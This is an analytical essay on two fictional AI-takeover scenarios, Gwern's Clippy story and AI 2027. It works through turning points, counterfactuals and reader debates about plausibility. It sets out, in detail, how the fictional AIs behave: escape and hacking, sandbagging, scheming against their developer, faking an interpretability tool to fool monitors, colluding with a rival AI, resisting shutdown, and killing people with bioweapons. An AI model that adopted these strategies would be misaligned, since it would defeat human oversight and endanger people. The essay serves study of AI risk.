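Clippy's failure to hide may not matter for humanity. According to Gwern, hiding would have made Clippy more likely to win, and people would have lost later instead of sooner. The extra time could have helped them only if somebody used it. A European division of MoogleBook has already found that this kind of jump can happen under a much wider range of conditions than researchers believed, and it publishes the result two years later. If Clippy had waited, it might therefore have faced better-informed defenders or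 other AIs like itself.

### One week

On Friday Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency that lets it create coins without anyone noticing at first. On Saturday traders and the currency's developers work out what has happened, quickly by human standards, but Clippy has already cashed out. It spends the money on rented computing power. When a cloud company wants to speak to a customer before approving a large order, Clippy appears on a video call with an artificial face.

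By Sunday Clippy is spending $50 million an hour. Even $500 million would last only ten hours at that rate, so it soon needs computers it doesn't have to pay for. It uses the rented machines to search for a way to get them. Gwern borrows a rule from game-playing programs that ten times as much computing for search adds about 200 Elo points, the units used to rate chess players. That raises an even chance of winning to about 75%. A hundredfold increase adds 400 points and raises the chance to about 91%. Clippy then finds a serious flaw in Linux, which runs a vast number of internet-connected devices, and quietly takes over about a billion of the more powerful ones.

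On Monday the copies start harassing the security and AI researchers who might work out what is happening. They get some researchers fired by faking hateful posts in their style, and they use tailored propaganda and blackmail on everyone else they can reach. Humanity's best chance to stop them comes the same day, when strange patterns in markets and social media cause LevAIthan to start up. LevAIthan is a government laboratory's AI, about a hundred times as big as HQU. Its builders have split it into many weaker models that communicate only in readable English or code, and they sometimes swap a person in for one of the models so that no secret message can get through. These precautions work, but they make LevAIthan so slow that its advice to "push the big red button now, you monkeys" arrives only later that day.

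The middle managers who read this are not allowed to push the button, but they can check for a false alarm before bothering their superiors. They run LevAIthan again and begin auditing gigabytes of its intermediate work. Meanwhile, Clippy attacks the laboratory with hijacked drones. The attack sets off LevAIthan's emergency systems, which use explosives to cut its power and connections.

Clippy gets into a secret private supercomputer on Tuesday. On Wednesday a few people take apart one of its smaller copies and realize what it is. The best-organized parts of the internet begin shutting down on Thursday, just as Clippy2, a new and much larger model, finishes training. The shutdown helps Clippy because law-abiding companies go offline while countless smaller networks keep running, and some governments treat the shutdown as an act of war. Clippy2 matches the best human minds at almost everything.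 It designs swarms of microscopic machines to kill people, and Gwern hints at nuclear war as well. Under "1 Month", Clippy launches the remaining missiles, apparently toward the stars, because it can't be completely sure that the universe is empty. It had rejected hiding for almost the same reason.

Gwern also estimates how much computing the week involved. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, which makes about 33,000 device-days. Clippy devotes half a billion devices to research for seven days, or 3.5 billion device-days. That is about 107,000 times as much as HQU used, which Gwern rounds to 100,000. The estimate is slightly high because Clippy doesn't have the devices until Sunday. LevAIthan, the largest earlier run, was 100 times the size of HQU, so Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much computing as LevAIthan.

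Gwern then concludes that Clippy accounts for 90% of all the computing ever spent on the largest AI runs, and humanity for 10%. This doesn't follow from the rule in the paragraph before it, by which a period when a total grows k-fold accounts for (k − 1)/k of the new total. With k = 1,000, that is 99.9%. Counting run by run gives nearly the same result. If the largest run doubles in size each time, all the runs before Clippy's add up to about twice the last of them, so Clippy's share is 1,000/1,002, or 99.8%. A share of 90% would fit a tenfold increase. The passage gives no reason for the lower number, and the annotated version, which shows the links, has the same text. The 90% looks like a slip, and nothing in the plot depends on it.

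### Which human lapses mattered?

Gwern describes at least eight occasions on which people could have done something differently. The removal test gives very different answers for them:

- MoogleBook trains HQU on live websites. Without this HQU couldn't have escaped that night in the way it did. The policy has an obvious commercial purpose, though, so other companies presumably do the same.
- The researcher is asleep. If he had been watching his graphs at 3 a.m., he would have seen a small bump and probably gone to bed.
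- The alarms ignore 50 terabytes of outgoing data. A working alarm would have exposed Clippy when there was one copy of it on one known computer. If somebody had acted on it within a few hours, the story would have ended there.
- Nobody reads the logs afterwards. They show a strangely long episode with no reward, from a system that almost always gets near-perfect scores. An auditor who saw this on Friday might have warned other companies before Clippy took over the billion devices on Sunday, but would have had to understand it quickly.
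- MoogleBook's European division keeps its discovery to itself. Gwern writes only that the researcher would have been less surprised if he had known about it, so he would probably have started the run anyway.
- Censors leave "paperclip" off their list. Whether this matters depends on whether HQU would have come up with the plan by itself.
- Cloud companies approve huge orders after a video call. Stricter checks would have slowed Clippy down, but it was also using stolen accounts and paying people for access to their computers.
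- The laboratory's managers have no authority to act. If they had pushed the button on Monday, they might have stopped Clippy2, which needed several more days of training over the internet. Gwern never explains what the button does, and by then the smaller copies were already everywhere.

The researcher's hangover is one of the least important lapses in the story. The missed alarm and the live websites matter far more, and both result from decisions MoogleBook made long before that night. Clippy becomes practically impossible to delete on Sunday but is not yet clever enough to beat everybody. The point of no return therefore seems to come between Sunday evening, when Clippy takes over the devices, and Thursday, when Clippy2 is ready.

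Very few people could have made an informed choice. The researcher never finds out what he has done. On Monday, he is too busy arguing on social media to follow up some unresolved points from his paper. Only the laboratory's managers receive a clear warning in time, and they don't pass it on to anyone who could act on it.

### Luck and what was bound to happen

Much of the plot depends on luck. HQU happens to improve early, then makes a leap that researchers thought would take a model at least a hundred times larger than any in existence. It can reach a vulnerable website whose computer has enough storage. A flawed cryptocurrency worth billions has just come on the market, and an eccentric billionaire owns an almost unprotected supercomputer.

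Gwern treats the tendencies behind the takeover as close to inevitable. A system that learns to solve enough different problems also learns that taking control of its surroundings usually helps. A system trained on human writing learns to imitate people with goals. Software written by people always contains more undiscovered flaws. People also don't follow their own safety rules, and Gwern spends a long paragraph listing things they are supposed to do but don't always do, from brushing their teeth to not launching bombers because of a bear.

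If the tendencies are as strong as this, most of the lucky events are replaceable. Without the cryptocurrency, Clippy could have stolen money another way, as it does on Sunday by tricking employees of a games company. Without HQU's leap, some other model would probably have made a similar one within a few years, because the European division has found that such leaps are fairly easy to achieve. A takeover was therefore likely at some point, even though the particular night was an accident. But this argument relies on the European discovery, which Gwern made up. If such leaps were as rare as the researchers in the story thought, removing one lucky run might have prevented a takeover for decades.

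### The debate about plausibility

The most basic complaint in the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* came from a reader who couldn't work out HQU's design. HQU sometimes seems to be a population of programs bred over many generations, and sometimes a single program that remembers everything that has happened to it. If one short trial can produce something as capable as Clippy, and companies can afford immense numbers of trials, why hadn't slightly weaker models already taken over? Luck could explain why this run succeeded when previous ones didn't, but not why the world is still so easy to rob when, as Gwern mentions, any HQU should program better than 99% of people.

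*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a rebuttal posted on LessWrong, mainly objects that Gwern imagines a "single actor world". It argues that if a general-purpose AI can find a flaw in Linux over a weekend, thousands of specialized AIs would have found it years earlier, and either criminals would have exploited it or engineers would have fixed it. The same goes for flaws in the cryptocurrency and for tricks that manipulate people online. The rebuttal also argues that Clippy probably couldn't turn stolen coins into huge amounts of computing power, because banks, exchanges and cloud companies all check large transactions and may insist on meeting the customer.

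Commenters there disagreed sharply about computer security. One pointed out that finding a flaw doesn't mean fixing it, because an industry sells undisclosed flaws to governments, which keep them secret. Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw and update every machine. The critics of the rebuttal seem to be right on this point, and in 2026 researchers using AI found critical flaws in very widely used software. Another commenter suggested that Clippy could hire people to attend the meetings.

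The rebuttal is more convincing about the absence of rivals. Even a commenter who defended general-purpose AI found it somewhat implausible that one engineer could train Clippy in a world without many specialized models of similar size, unless regulation had held them back. The Taipei Entente might have done that, but Gwern says little about it apart from the limit.

The cryptocurrency flaw led to a longer argument with Gwern. A cryptography researcher objected that the flaw involves floating-point numbers, a way of storing approximate decimals, and that the kind of currency in the story never uses them because they would slow a calculation from about a second to minutes or hours. Gwern replied that people in cryptocurrency do foolish things all the time, and cited a real currency that uses base three even though computers use base two. In the story, the designers also chose floating-point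 numbers deliberately, to hide a flaw they meant to exploit. That makes the episode less absurd, but it is still an odd choice for a story that relies so much on technical accuracy.

The same critic thought that Clippy would run at least 100,000 times more slowly on scattered rented computers than on MoogleBook's tightly connected chips. This objection is more serious, because such a slowdown would cancel out the entire 100,000-fold gain in computing. Gwern answered that much of the work consists of separate trials that hardly need to communicate, and that a real project training small models on volunteers' computers had been slowed only about fivefold. Clippy could also seize a supercomputer for anything that needed one. Gwern's answer is more convincing, because the critic's estimate came partly from specialized Bitcoin-mining chips, which are a poor guide to neural networks. But the fivefold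 figure may not hold for a model as large as Clippy2.

The dispute over the MuZero link was about whether a network can learn to search ahead internally. The objector said that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. Another commenter replied that the designers train the network to predict the results of that search, so it might learn to do some of the searching itself. The objector was unconvinced and wanted to see the network beat human Go players without the built-in search. The reply shows that a network could learn to search internally, but not that MuZero's network does.

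Other objections concerned Clippy's reward. One reader noted that common number formats can represent infinity, so if Clippy can edit its own reward, it could set it to infinity on the first day and have nothing left to gain from conquering the world. Another added that if every plan has some chance of leading to an infinite reward, all plans are equally good, and Clippy has no reason to prefer conquest to doing nothing. A possible answer is that Clippy judges each plan with its existing reward estimate, which may not be able to represent infinity. A different commenter questioned whether training would produce a pure reward-seeker, since it reinforces whatever has earned reward in the past, and HQU has never earned any by taking over a world. Gwern's story depends on HQU generalizing from ordinary rewards to one it has only imagined.

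Readers also criticised the ending. One objected that making new machines takes factories and physical labour, and that by attacking so openly Clippy risks a panic in which people switch everything off. Gwern replied that readers kept overlooking the nuclear war and the artificial plagues, and that switching everything off is harder than it sounds. Russia had spent about a decade preparing to cut just itself off from the internet, and Ukraine was running drones over satellite links. Another commenter accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted that it would last long afterwards. Power stations would stop without fuel or workers, and Clippy would have to keep mines, pipelines, data centres and robots going with whatever robots existed before the attack. It would spend years rebuilding an economy, and a badly timed solar storm could still destroy it.

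## Who shapes events in AI 2027 before the story splits in two?

Most of the story's turning points between mid-2025 and the split in October 2027 are decisions by executives, spies, officials and researchers. Clippy gets loose because nobody is watching it, but in *AI 2027* a safety team constantly tests the most advanced AIs, older AIs check their work, and none of them tries to escape.

### Writing forwards from the present

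Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had tried the method before. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he imagined 2022 in detail, assumed it had happened, worked out 2023 from there, and continued to 2026. He argued that most authors arrange their stories to reach an ending they already know, which real events don't have. He admitted that he sometimes kept a step he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He had meant to go on to superhuman AI but "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the EA Forum.

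The essay turned out to be surprisingly accurate. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed its predictions with him. He had foreseen training runs costing over $100 million, AIs that write notes to themselves while they work, and useful AI assistants by 2026. He had also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they didn't. Another prediction was that AI propaganda would help divide the internet into separate ideological territories. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that the US limited chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than in the essay.

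This record is better evidence for the first half of *AI 2027* than for the second. The 2021 essay is mostly about trends that thousands of people contribute to, and little in it depends on what one spy or official does in a particular month. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers a shorter period but more technological change, which probably makes it harder to get right.

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. In the AXRP interview of August 2026, Lifland explained why the team couldn't just choose the most likely event at each step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, an ordinary month is always more likely, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event over 30 months is about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Lifland thinks the finished scenario probably has too few extraordinary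 events.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players, including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, after China has stolen the leading company's AI, because the team doesn't think its predictions beyond that point are close to robust. Most games end with superhuman AI, which follows human intentions in some games but not others. In some games China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The published plot from April onwards is therefore one of many that people have produced from much the same starting point.

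### OpenBrain and the people around it

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research and use them to build better ones. The AI Futures Project measures the result by comparing the company's progress on algorithms with what it could achieve without AI help.

| Date | Newest system | Speed of research | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Break work into small pieces and check it |
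| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Manage teams of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Choose what to study; the AIs do the coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times | Mostly try to keep up |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 times | Contribute little to the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Barely follow it |

These speed-ups apply to only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall progress only about five times as fast. Computing power also limits the research. In March OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast, because the programmers have to wait for experiments and don't always know which ones to run.

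If each speed in the table lasts until the next one, OpenBrain does more than nine years' worth of human research between January and September 2027, two-thirds of it in August and September. The story's monthly sections therefore cover very unequal amounts of research.

The authors estimated these later stages by asking how long people would need without AI. For the step from an AI that does all the coding to one that does all the research, they guessed 3.5 years. AI help multiplies the pace by 5 at the start of this step and by 25 at the end. If the multiplier grows exponentially, it equals 5 × 5ᵖ when a fraction p of the step is complete, and the whole step takes

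3.5 × ∫₀¹ dp / (5 × 5ᵖ) ≈ 0.35 years,

or about four months. The scenario allows five, from March to August. The calculation is fine, but if people would really need seven years, the step takes twice as long. Lifland told AXRP that these guesses about human-only research were the weakest part of the method. The team's separate model of the period before March also contained a mistake, because it ignored the tendency of discoveries to get harder to find, and so made AI help look more effective than it should have.

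OpenBrain's American rivals have little influence on events. In July 2027 they release AIs that are nearly as good as the one OpenBrain was using in January, realize they are losing, and ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down. But OpenBrain already has the President's support, and it responds by releasing a cheap version of Agent-3 that is better than any of theirs. In August the White House makes a contingency plan to take over the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain.

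China matters far more, although in mid-2026 its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain and the country has only 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese leadership starts bringing the best researchers and most new chips together under DeepCent. Its intelligence agencies also prepare to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards, so they must decide whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model.

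Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. They use an insider's credentials and copy it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. An AI that monitors the network raises the alarm too late to stop the theft. The US President retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because the Chinese have already cut their main data centre off from outside networks.

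By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs make research ten times as fast, as OpenBrain's did in June. In October people in the story still put the lag at two months, but those two months now cover far more research. By the table's figures, OpenBrain did about 20 months' worth of human research in June and July, and about 75 in August and September.

In January 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. Just ten of those employees are on the alignment team, which tries to give the AIs the goals that OpenBrain intends. According to the AI Futures Project, only the executive branch could stop OpenBrain at this stage, because Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little. In February, the President considers nationalizing the company but decides against it on the advice of tech industry leaders. In May, some employees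 who sympathize with AI safety are pushed out under new security rules, for fear that they might talk to the press.

In September Agent-3, which has been checking Agent-4's work, warns the safety team about it. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its internal workings. Noise should make it worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting some of its ability into doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The team asks the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

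In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress sends out subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans now call AI the country's most important problem. None of them decides what happens to Agent-4. The White House, already nervous, sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, and the story splits when the committee votes.

### Misalignment without an awakening

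According to the fullest version of the authors' explanation, which Manuel reposted, the AI's goals in *AI 2027* change gradually during training. Nothing before the split resembles the moment in Gwern's story when HQU acquires an "I" at 3 a.m.

An AI that has only learned to predict text can imitate any author and has no fixed character. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to have the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Then the company trains it to complete long, difficult tasks, and its character begins to shift. Agent-3 learns not to count a convenient half-truth as dishonest, or to put being helpful above being honest. It also picks up habits that are useful for almost any task, such as gathering resources and impressing people. At first it does these things to be a better assistant. But working through that justification every time takes effort, so training gradually removes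 the justification, and the habits remain as goals in their own right.

Agent-2 mostly does what its developers want, although it flatters them. Agent-3 is dishonest when nobody can check, but it isn't plotting anything. It tries to train Agent-4 to follow OpenBrain's written principles and fails for much the same reasons as the humans did. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and further training leaves it adversarially misaligned and willing to scheme against OpenBrain. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being switched off, but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself.

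Each step is plausible, and there is some evidence for the early ones. OpenAI caught a model cheating on its tests partly from its reasoning, which included the phrase "let's hack." There is much less evidence that the process would lead to scheming, or that it would do so by September 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the AIs' goals on a whiteboard and had no alignment forecast comparable to its forecast of computing power. The team made the AIs misaligned largely because that was its middle view. Lifland gave the particular goals in the story perhaps a 10–20% chance and was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to succeed. If OpenBrain's training had worked, there would be no AI takeover in either branch, so the plot depends on an assumption the team could do little to test.

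The story also depends on an engineering decision OpenBrain makes in March 2027. Until then its AIs reason in written English, which people can read. OpenBrain switches them to what AI 2027 calls neuralese, in which an AI passes long lists of numbers back to itself. A word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, and a list of several thousand numbers can carry more than 1,000 times as much. The AIs can think better this way, but people can no longer follow their reasoning. If the AIs were still reasoning in mostly honest English, the AI Futures Project says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It adds that companies might lose this advantage in other ways, for instance by training AIs to make their written reasoning look nice.

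### Why Agent-4 stays

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. Agent-4 is far more capable and runs much of the company's cybersecurity, so it could presumably escape if it tried. The AI Futures Project thinks Agent-4 has little reason to, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility as long as it appears aligned. That includes designing its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

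Lifland made this argument more fully on AXRP. Because the leading companies own most of the world's advanced chips, an escaped AI would have only those it could take unnoticed, and the AIs still inside the companies would soon overtake it. The more widely it spread, the more likely people would be to discover it and unite against it. An AI that stays can become the adviser company leaders rely on for every important decision, then do the same in government. Agent-4 has the best computers in the world from the start, so it doesn't have to spend its first week stealing money and computers as Clippy does.

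AI 2027 gives three reasons why Agent-4 might try to escape rather than stay in the data centre, as it does in the story. It might find its successor's goals too hard to control. If it were caught escaping, the punishment might be mild, because a company in a race would hurry through the repairs. And copies outside the data centre could act quickly and aggressively without human approval. Lifland considers the first reason the strongest, since an AI that expects its replacement to have different goals will lose if it stays. An AI could also threaten the world with a biological weapon before it becomes superhuman at everything, or let a foreign government "steal" it and provide the chips.

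Agent-4 can build an AI with the goals Agent-4 wants, although OpenBrain's researchers can't do the same with theirs. Lifland acknowledges that if alignment is hard for people, it is probably hard for AIs too. But Agent-4 can put perhaps a thousand times as much effort into the problem, and passing on goals that an AI already has may be easier than instilling new ones. Success is therefore plausible but far from certain, and Agent-4 also has to avoid being noticed.

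Somebody does notice, within a month. By staying, Agent-4 allows a committee to switch it off, and it survives only if a majority decides not to. AI 2027 shows why staying could be the better choice, but its plot suggests that staying is still risky.

### The theft, the discovery and the leak

If China never stole Agent-2, its spies would still pass on research secrets until August, but DeepCent would have to train its own AI with about half of OpenBrain's computing power. OpenBrain's American rivals are about six months behind, judging by what they release in July, and DeepCent might be no closer. In that case, OpenBrain's leaders could not say that a pause would hand China the lead within two months, which is the main argument for carrying on.

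That could easily change a 6–4 vote, but it might not. OpenBrain has a similar lead in 2026 and uses it to go faster, although at that point nobody has evidence of an AI scheming against the company. The theft is also hard to remove without changing more of the story. AI 2027 says that no AI company is likely to have security good enough to stop China in the near future. Chinese intelligence would surely have tried again if the February attempt had failed, so although the theft matters a great deal, it probably doesn't matter that it happened on that particular night.

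If nobody had discovered Agent-4's sabotage, there would be no memo, no leak and no proposal to stop using Agent-4, which would go on to build a successor loyal to itself. The story would then have only the takeover ending. The AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, because it is already better than people at this kind of work and a real company might put less effort into checking. So the characters get to choose only because of some luck, and in many similar futures the AI would take over without a vote.

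The leak matters less than the discovery. Without the leak, OpenBrain's leaders would probably have decided alone, and in Lifland's retelling they had already chosen to keep going when the whistleblower acted. This would probably lead to the race ending again. The White House was worried about OpenBrain's power before the memo came out and might have stepped in anyway, but perhaps too late. The leak gives government employees a say in the decision while Agent-4 is still the newest system.

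Removing the discovery or the leak therefore doesn't prevent the takeover, because both give people a chance to stop it. The theft makes them less likely to use that chance. In a reply to media criticism, the AI Futures Project also said that it had tried not to let the plot depend too heavily on AIs manipulating people, and that its overall forecast would stay the same if AIs turned out to be bad at manipulation. This seems right for the events before the split, because although Agent-4 has to hide what it is doing, people are persuaded mostly by their fear of China.

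### What if several companies had been close?

Nearly everything important in the plot happens inside one company, OpenBrain, even though the story has many actors. The theft, the sabotage and the leak all start there, and China's best AI is a stolen OpenBrain model. Agent-3 checks Agent-4, which began as a copy of it, so a mistake in training Agent-3 can affect both.

Lifland told AXRP that this was partly due to timing. When the team began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the simplest prediction was that one company would stay ahead. By the time of publication the leading companies looked closer together, but the team kept the single leader because changing it would have affected events throughout the scenario. Lifland now expects a close race and thinks the team could have predicted this, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more computing power sooner, which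 other companies could match.

In a close race, companies would probably release their best AIs sooner, so the public would know more. In the story, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, and the public first hears of Agent-4 from a newspaper. Power would also be less concentrated, and some companies' AIs might be aligned even if others' weren't. But companies that don't trust one another might race even harder. If OpenBrain had three equal rivals, stopping Agent-4 wouldn't protect anyone from a similar AI at another company, and the theft would matter less because someone would be close behind OpenBrain anyway.

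Agent-4's decision about whether to escape would change too. It would have less reason to escape because other companies' AIs could help hunt for it. But if a rival had an aligned AI that could prove Agent-4 was misaligned, Agent-4 might have to escape before it lost everything.

Lifland thinks a close race might not stay close. In a fast takeoff, a company two months ahead can get much more out of each chip than its competitors, so it may be able to buy their chips. The government may also come to rely on one company's AIs and listen mainly to its chief executive. A race between several equal companies could therefore still leave one in OpenBrain's position, but later and after a harder race.

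## How much depends on the committee vote in AI 2027?

In October 2027 OpenBrain's new oversight committee decides whether the company should stop using Agent-4. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and humanity is dead less than three years later. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people go on to settle the solar system. Either vote would have been reversed if two members of the majority had switched sides.

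The two endings share the same events up to the vote, including the evidence the members hear. The AI Futures Project attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are present in the other ending too. The majority that votes to continue also takes some account of the warning. The chief executive, who is only pretending to be neutral, has suggested a compromise that even a worried member could support without much guilt: Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company proceeds at almost full speed.

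### The race ending

OpenBrain edits Agent-4's written principles and retrains it a little, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is still as misaligned as before, but more careful. Its main job is to design Agent-5. It can do most of the work of making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 openly, because this looks much like making Agent-5 loyal to OpenBrain. Agent-4 has conflicting drives and hasn't worked out what it ultimately wants, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

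Agent-5 is ready in November. OpenBrain still uses older AIs to watch it, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 are less capable than Agent-5 and cost more to run, which is hard to justify. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading AIs' thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and it gives Agent-5 more freedom.

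The same month, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and the race continues.

By December, senior politicians and military leaders spend hours a day talking to Agent-5. It slants its advice slightly and arranges favours between them. An open coup might succeed, but people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so it doesn't try one. The AI Futures Project calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

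In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but the government, advised by Agent-5, manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments then set up special economic zones where AIs can build factories without the usual permits. At first the AIs do this by instructing human workers through their phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

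In 2029 the two heavily armed countries make peace. Each agrees to replace its AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The treaty is a sham, because Consensus-1 is really a compromise between two misaligned AIs. It now has no rival, and by 2030 its factories need the land where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans.

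### Why the AI waits

About two and a half years pass between the last month of human control and the killing. When the host of AXRP asked why an AI so much cleverer than people would take so long, Lifland replied that it has very little to lose by waiting. It is already confident that people won't take back control, and it would lose only a tiny fraction of its eventual resources by reaching the stars a few years later. An unpredictable disaster such as a solar flare might be a reason to hurry, but attacking in 2027 would destroy the workforce that runs its power stations and chip factories. The AI spends 2028 and 2029 building an economy that can manage without people.

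This answers the objection Gwern's readers made to Clippy, that it kills everyone while it still needs them. The answer depends on how fast robots can build more robots. The AI Futures Project thinks a fully robotic economy could double in about a year, partly because a car factory already makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It also says economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so it would then double every 20/10¹·⁵ ≈ 0.63 years, or seven to eight months.

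If robot production grew at that rate from a million a month at the end of 2028, the factories would make about 46 million more robots by the middle of 2030, or one for every 180 people. That seems too few to fill the economic zones and large parts of the ocean, as the robot economy does in the story. Growth would have to become much faster, or Consensus-1 might have to wait longer. The team thinks doubling times of a few weeks are possible eventually, but Lifland said they hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

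The AI might also never attack. Lifland said on AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at less than 50%, and that many of the team were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take the AI very few resources. If it cared about them even slightly, it might, for example, move them all to Antarctica. Without the biological weapons, people in the race ending would live longer but have no more power. The AI has taken over by about the end of 2027, and it decides to kill them later.

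### The slowdown ending

When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its half a million copies share. The copies then have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker AIs can read everything. Agent-4 has told many lies, and its copies now have to invent new ones to cover for them. The safety team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who increase the team's expertise fivefold and make it less prone to groupthink.

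The researchers then isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for humans. But the researchers are experts and keep asking for details, and the versions contradict one another. The team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem of understanding what goes on inside a neural network, and has hidden the solution so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down.

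Next the team builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 makes research go 20 times as fast as it would with people alone, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice any serious plotting. According to a footnote, the team uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, which is hard to reconcile with the team having just shut Agent-4 down.

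By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which has the intended goals. To get there, the researchers try one training method after another, each time reading the resulting AI's thoughts and comparing them with the goals they wanted. Safer-3 is harder for people to understand, but Safer-2 can check it. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which in April is far smarter than any human in every field. By then, AIs have written most of the tests and arguments meant to show that they are safe. Some of the safety team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because China is too close.

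China has caught up because OpenBrain spent October training a weaker AI than the one it already had. To protect the company, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The rivals' chief executives cooperate in return for places in the merged project.

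In December China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither country wants to be seen giving in, and they agree on nothing. In February Safer-3 sets out the President's options, and he chooses to try to beat China rather than make a deal.

The AIs eventually make the deal themselves. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it is misaligned and would gladly betray China for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about a peace treaty. Both countries sign it and start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs, including Consensus-1, which enforces the agreement. A country that cheats after replacing 30% of its chips would have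 to fight that 30% as well as its opponent. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that both AIs have been planning for years. Elections follow, and countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

The oversight committee, which now includes the President and the heads of several technology companies, controls the AIs. Some members have fantasized about taking over the world. They hold back because their allies might betray them, because every member can see the others' conversations with the AIs, and because an AI that thinks in English would have trouble hiding a secret loyalty. The AI Futures Project expects that the committee will eventually have to either give up its power or use the AIs to end democracy, and considers both plausible. It thinks the members would most likely have decided this among themselves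 in 2028, even if nobody outside could tell.

Two votes decide whether humanity survives, but they don't clearly decide whether there is a takeover, because the ending in which humanity survives may contain one too. In that ending, a few Americans with an obedient AI come to dominate the world, and the Chinese government falls to a plot that the White House could foresee. Whether the Americans' control lasts depends on what the committee does next.

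### Does the vote decide the outcome?

In the story, the vote easily passes the removal test, because changing it changes the ending. But the team chose the slowdown ending in advance, so that branch can't show what would usually follow a vote to slow down. To judge how much depends on the vote, we can look at the chances people still have after a vote to continue and the luck they still need after a vote to slow down.

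In the race ending, OpenBrain could have decided in November not to use Agent-5, and the committee could have refused to give Agent-5 more freedom. The President could have accepted China's offer. As late as December, the government could probably have shut Agent-5 down, and officials had agreed in August to set up an emergency system for doing so. China's offer looks like the best of these chances to change course, because it needed only one person's consent and would have removed the main argument for racing. In that sense, the President's answer matters about as much as the committee's vote.

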